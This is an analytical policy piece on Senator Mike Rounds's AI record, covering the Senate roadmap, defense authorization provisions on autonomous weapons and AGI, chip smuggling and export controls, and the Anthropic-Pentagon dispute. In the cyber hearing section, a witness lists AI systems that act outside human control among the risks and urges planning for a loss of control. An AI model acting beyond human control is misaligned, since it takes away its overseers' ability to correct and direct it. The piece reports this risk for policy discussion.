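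On biological weapons, the senators referred committees to the advice of the NSCAI and a separate commission on biotechnology, including on how to keep adversaries from obtaining what they would need. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the emphasis on what particular systems can do rather than how much computing power they use. She regretted that the senators had not asked Congress to clarify who is liable for models with dangerous biological abilities.

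The roadmap also asked committees to address AI's growing demand for electricity so that the United States could "remain competitive with the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) and keep energy costs down.

### Critics and Schumer's reply

Many critics thought the senators had asked for too little. One former White House official called the roadmap "too flimsy to protect our values," Fortune (2024) reported. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, called it a wish list with a firm price of $32 billion.

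Thirteen groups contributed to a rival report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They objected to spending that much public money without any commitment to regulate. They also complained that the national security forum included no critics of the technology used to police migrants. The forum did include some critics, since the ACLU and the Brennan Center both attended.

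The Future of Life Institute was more sympathetic, but feared that leaving so much to committees would delay legislation until it was too late. According to Frazier, Schumer responded to such complaints by saying that the group had never meant to write legislation and wanted to inform the committees. FedScoop quoted him as saying, "It's going to be done by the committees." He hoped they would produce bipartisan bills by the end of the year.

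His answer describes the roadmap correctly, but it is weak because the four senators had justified their group by saying that AI does not fit neatly into any one committee's area, and then handed the work back to the committees. This mattered less for military AI, because the Armed Services committees clearly have authority over it and write a bill that passes every year.

### What happened to the money

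Congress did not pass the emergency spending bill. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Schumer could no longer set its schedule. The NDAA could not replace that bill, because it authorizes spending but does not provide the money.

Rounds continued to call for public research funding. At the AI+ Expo in Washington in June 2025, he said that researchers needed tools "to work faster and more effectively" and compared the moment to the space race, according to Nextgov's *Republican legislators voice support for public funding in AI research*. A month earlier, he and Heinrich had asked the public how to modernize the country's scientific infrastructure for AI. The day before Rounds spoke at the expo, Young said that public research spending should double, but Nextgov quotes no figure from Rounds.

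He again paired the request with a call for "light" regulation that would keep AI development from moving to China. He also said that the Chinese Communist Party gains speed by uniting government and industry, and that the best American response was closer communication between companies and the government.

### The defense bills for fiscal 2025 to 2027

The roadmap's defense recommendations did better than its funding request, although the roadmap didn't necessarily cause the later laws that match it. For example, Congress had already ordered the Pentagon in the fiscal 2024 NDAA to brief it on any change to Directive 3000.09, months before the roadmap came out.

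The clearest success for Rounds himself is a pilot program for AI software in Defense Department depots, shipyards and factories, which fits the senators' advice to use AI for military logistics. His office's *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package* lists the program among his bills and notes that the Senate had included it in its draft of the fiscal 2025 NDAA. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reports that it was also in the final text.

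ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, lists several other provisions of that law that resemble the roadmap:

- yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons
- a working group to coordinate military AI with allies
- a pilot program on AI and biotechnology for national security
- a duty for a Pentagon council to assess AI models for security risks and plan against adversaries gaining access to them

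The last of these deals with part of the theft problem, but nothing on ETO's list creates the classification test. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the law also made it US policy that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons. That is close to what the Future of Life Institute wanted, but a policy statement is weaker than the legal separation from CJADC2 that the institute had asked for.

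The fiscal 2026 NDAA addressed AGI by ordering the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By January 31, 2027, the committee must give Congress a forecast of advanced AI, an assessment of what rivals are doing, and a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. This covers much of what the senators wanted, but Congress gave the job to the department that would use the technology. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only quarterly. The deadline for creating it was April 1, 2026, but as of June 30 there was no public sign that it existed.

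The same law requires security standards for contractors that develop or host AI for the Pentagon, covering insider threats and tampering. Officials must weigh those protections against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning that a system may not do what people intend. Rounds had ranked the risks in much the same way in 2023.

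Congress at first chose to require notifications about waivers of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, rather than write the policy into law. The fiscal 2026 law gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell Congress about any waiver and explain it. This lets lawmakers object but does not limit what the Pentagon can waive. In June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, which showed how easily an administration can reopen a policy that is not law.

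The fiscal 2027 bill could change that. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee, on which Rounds sits, had approved another. As drafted, the House version would make the Pentagon update its policy within a year and include procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate committee's version would write much more detailed rules into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of adopting the stricter standard the Future of Life Institute wanted, and it does not directly address waivers.

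## Chips, cyber operations and military use of AI, 2025 and 2026

On March 25, 2025, soon after he again became chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, Rounds held a hearing on cyber operations, which the roadmap had covered in a single sentence. Earlier that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American officials with a strong model called R1. Unless the United States acted soon, Rounds said in his opening statement, "China will not be playing catch up. We will." The transcript is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

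### What the witnesses advised

Jim Mitre of RAND talked mostly about AGI, which he thought plausible enough that the military should plan for it. He listed five problems it could cause:

- a sudden "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back
- a broader shift in the balance of power as militaries adopt AGI
- step-by-step help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons
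- systems that act on their own, outside human control
- a race for superiority that starts a conflict instead of deterring one

Rounds told Mitre that "we can't slow down on the development of AI," because competitors would then outpace the United States. He had taken the same position in 2023, but this time he also asked how to keep going without losing sight of the dangers. Mitre agreed that the country should stay at the forefront. Mitre wanted officials to learn what the newest models can do, let military operators experiment with them, and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

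Rounds did not address the two points in Mitre's testimony that are hardest to reconcile with viewing AI as a race. Mitre warned that the race itself could lead to war, and said that in military history, adopting a new technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AI, the United States could keep its lead in research and still fall behind militarily.

Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, thought this was already happening. He said China was ahead on data, the two countries were tied on algorithms, and the United States led only in computing power. According to Tadross, China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labeling data in 2024, against less than $100 million by the United States, and the Chinese military had signed 81 contracts with language model companies in the first half of that year. Tadross had a commercial reason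 to stress data, but he gave a good example of how the U.S. military wastes it. After a command staff finishes an exercise, he said, the military wipes or shelves the hard drives that recorded how the staff worked together, although those records could help train and test AI for the same work.

Tadross wanted the Pentagon to build a shared store of data, set a goal of widespread AI use within five years, and buy software faster. David Ferris of Cohere, which builds AI for governments and businesses, recommended smaller, mission-specific models, some of which can run on two chips. He also suggested raising the $250,000 limit under which a contracting officer can buy without competition, at least for urgent AI needs. A higher limit would get tools to units sooner but remove a check on spending, and Cohere would be among the sellers.

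Rounds also asked whether companies and the Pentagon had a regular place to exchange questions and ideas. Mitre said they did not have one "in a structured and systematic way."

### People in, on and over the loop

Rounds asked all three witnesses how much of the decision to fire a weapon humans should leave to machines. He said a person in the loop makes the decision, a person on the loop arms a system and then lets it act, and a person over the loop is not engaged at all. Ferris said the military was using AI with people in and on the loop, but not yet over it.

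Rounds gave the example of a ship under missile attack. Crews in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthis were firing on American ships, could have less than a minute to respond. At that speed, few people would insist that a human approve each interception. But Tadross pointed out that existing ship defenses, such as Aegis, follow fixed rules with very clear triggers. An AI system would need much more testing, and retraining whenever its surroundings changed. The missile example therefore supports automation, but it doesn't show that the Navy needs newer AI for that.

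Missile defense offers little guidance on attack, because an incoming missile is an obvious threat, while a vehicle on the ground may belong to a civilian. Rounds also asked about offensive weapons, and repeated his claim that loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh had chosen targets without a human in the loop, a claim Bode and Watts had found uncertain. Ferris answered that AI should prepare the decision and a person should still make it. Jacky Rosen of Nevada, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried about people on the ground if nobody remained in the loop.

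### Cyber Command and intelligence

At a later hearing, Rounds asked Lieutenant General William Hartman, the acting head of Cyber Command, what the command had done to speed up its five-year AI plan since DeepSeek released R1. Hartman said it had moved most of its AI task force from headquarters to the unit that carries out operations, which was running 90-day trials and expanding the ones that worked. The command had also put language models into its offensive tools and into the kits its teams use to hunt for intruders on other networks. He called the trials that protect the Pentagon's own network "very successful" but gave no figures, so the command's gains are hard to judge.

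Rounds has said less in public about intelligence, although he sits on the Intelligence Committee. In an October 2025 speech, reported in The Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China*, he said that AI could already search databases and "identify every single object out there." He connected this with Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defense system. He also warned about a separate technology, quantum computing, saying that China was working on it and that it could break the codes that protect state secrets.

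### Paying people to report smuggled chips

Rounds's main proposal on chips is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which he introduced with Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. It would reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips into China* describes how it would work:

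1. A whistleblower gives BIS original information about a violation.
2. If the report is credible, BIS must open a formal investigation within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days.
3. If the information leads to a fine, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

A $100 million fine would therefore yield an award of between $10 million and $30 million. Known terrorists and criminals could not collect, nor could federal employees acting as part of their jobs. The senators modeled the program on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

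Smuggling is a large enough problem to justify the effort. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, cited an Epoch AI estimate in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025 (*AI and the American Dream*, Feith 2026). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Feith also described a federal indictment that alleges a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. An operation of that size needs many people, and a reward of several million dollars might persuade one of them to report it.

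The reward depends on what the government collects, however. A large American supplier can pay a fine, but a shell company abroad may vanish before it pays anything. The bill also provides no new money, so BIS would have to meet the 60-day deadline with the staff it has, and the roadmap had already said that it needed more. And whistleblowers can only report violations, while Feith described several ways for Chinese companies to get American computing power that were legal, at least for a time:

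| Route | Would paid tips help? |
|---|---|
| Smuggling through other countries | Yes, if investigators can find someone to fine. |
| Renting chips in foreign data centers over the internet | No. The rules do not cover it. |
| Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries outside China | Only if they break the rules. BIS said in May 2026 that such purchases need a license, after an apparent gap of about a year. |
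| Sales that the US government has licensed | No. |

The office's release covers only the bill's introduction, and there is no sign of a later vote. In June 2026, Feith urged the Senate to enact six bills on chips and AI theft, which did not include this one. One of the six, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect smuggling. That could catch a diverted chip even if nobody informed on the smugglers, so the two bills would work well together.

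### Selling to China and withholding from it

At an economic forum in California in the spring of 2025, Rounds opposed a complete economic break with China. Fox News reported that he wanted to keep China as a trading partner without giving it American AI and chips. He also wanted China to use American products, which he hoped would shrink the market for Chinese companies' products. "They'll be using ours," he said. "And in using ours, they'll be our standards."

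These aims are compatible if the United States sells China ordinary products but withholds the best ones. Rounds probably meant something like this, since on a panel the same day he spoke of slowing China's access to "the most advanced types of technologies."

Chips are the hard case because a Chinese company will depend on an American chip only if it is better than the Chinese alternative, and a better chip also helps the company build better AI. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them in July. In December it also approved the stronger H200. Feith considered the H200 far better than any chip China could make in quantity, but China had received none by April 2026. He thought Beijing might be holding out for better chips or pushing its companies to buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker. If so, China can refuse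 to become dependent even when Washington is willing to sell.

At the hearing where Feith testified, some Republican senators argued for selling chips to China, saying that overly strict limits on American companies could help their Chinese competitors, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Feith answered that China had built its own solar, battery and high-speed rail industries without comparable American controls, so selling it chips would not end its drive for self-reliance and would help it train models in the meantime.

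Feith's argument is stronger on advanced chips. A chip keeps working for years after its sale, so a later cutoff affects only new purchases. Dependence on software updates and cloud services gives the United States more influence, because a supplier can stop them at any time. But a Chinese customer who rents chips over the internet has the computing power until the supplier cuts off access, and this is one of the gaps Feith wanted Congress to close.

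Rounds does not appear to have said publicly whether Nvidia should sell the H20 or H200 to China.

### Power and foreign students

Rounds told The Ripon Society in October 2025 that "we cannot lose this race" and that if the United States did, "we're going to be speaking Chinese." He did not explain how a lead in AI would produce that result. He also said that China had around 3,000 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity and was adding more than 300 a year, while the United States was not building enough.

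Generating capacity somewhat overstates the difference, because much of what China has added is solar and wind, which produce at full power only part of the time. Rounds was still right that data centers need electricity, and American chips may have to wait for it, which makes new power plants important to his plan. China has spare electricity but not enough chips, and Feith cited estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would have a combined computing capacity of only 1 to 2 percent of the American total. This makes the chip controls more valuable, since China would have the power to run exported chips.

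In 2023, Rounds had cited Einstein to argue for letting foreign scientists in. At the California forum, he asked for a "break" in elite universities admitting Chinese students with ties to the Communist Party, until the two countries had an enforceable agreement on intellectual property. He said China steals about $600 billion of intellectual property a year, more than the roughly $500 billion in annual trade between the countries.

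The two positions are compatible, since most foreign scientists are not Chinese students with party ties. But Rounds's reasoning applies to more people than his proposal does. He warned that China could pressure a student's family to make the student return, even if the student wanted to stay. China could do the same to almost anyone with relatives there. A policy that applied this reasoning consistently would turn away many people who might otherwise build AI in the United States, and some of them would presumably build it in China.

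### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use." Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations, and that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26.

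Rounds said he had not had a full briefing and would not comment on the issue until he got one, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. He added that AI was "here to stay" and that he wanted to keep developing the industry in the United States. Other Republicans in Congress were similarly careful.

Two of Rounds's goals conflict in this case. He wants the military to adopt AI quickly, which is a reason not to let a supplier restrict how the military uses its product. He also wants American AI companies to thrive, and the designation could have cost a leading one much of its business with defense contractors.

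On March 11, 2026, Rounds and Warner announced a bill for a federal commission on AI policy. "We ought to have these ground rules set," Warner said (Rundle, 2026, *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*). The announcement came days after the ban, but that does not prove the dispute prompted the bill. A commission would give Congress a way to consider what limits a company may set, though the Pentagon could sign many more contracts before the commission reported.

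In June the administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, restricting who abroad could use them. The roadmap had asked committees to consider such a step. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* described skepticism and caution in Congress.

### The hearings of May and June 2026

On May 13, Rounds asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, Brandon Williams, how they were using AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for applying AI to science. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript (2026), Wright expected AI to make nuclear weapons more robust, cheaper and easier to manufacture, and said rivals were behind but would do the same. Williams put his agency's AI spending that year at about $600 million and said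 it also used AI to detect nuclear materials. Rounds also asked what new resources or legal powers would speed this up, but neither man named any.

He next asked whether the national laboratories could keep up with the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. Williams said that industry would outspend the entire US government on AI. He said his agency had led the world in high-performance computing for decades but now had to keep pace with companies, which he called "a profound challenge."

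The answer helps explain why the Anthropic dispute mattered. The government decides how to use a weapon designed in its own laboratory, but if the best AI comes from a few companies, it has to bargain with them or accept weaker AI. More money would help government laboratories use AI, but Williams did not expect it to make them match the companies.

Rounds also took part in the June 11 Banking Committee hearing at which Feith testified. *Rounds Discusses AI at Senate Banking Committee Hearing* (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, 2026) names the witnesses but includes none of Rounds' questions. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that members of both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI.

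### The 2026 debate on slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, publicly agreed, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" and rejected the idea because he did not want to lose the lead over China.

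House Speaker Mike Johnson made nearly the same argument as Rounds had in 2023, that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quoted Johnson as saying that companies should slow down if they wanted to. Thune, by then the majority leader, was more open to legislation. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quoted him as saying of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." He was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but was unsure that it would advance.

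There is no public response from Rounds on record to Amodei's September appeal.

Warner has treated safety rules as compatible with competing against China. He wrote the chip bill with Rounds, and in August he joined four other Democratic senators in pressing the administration about its oversight of new models. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) called that oversight unpredictable. Whether the United States would lose its lead under stronger rules depends on the rule. Better protection against theft and distillation would slow Chinese labs that copy American models, so it could extend the lead. Mandatory testing before release would take time, but a few weeks of it would set the United States back much less than the open-ended halt that Rounds opposed.
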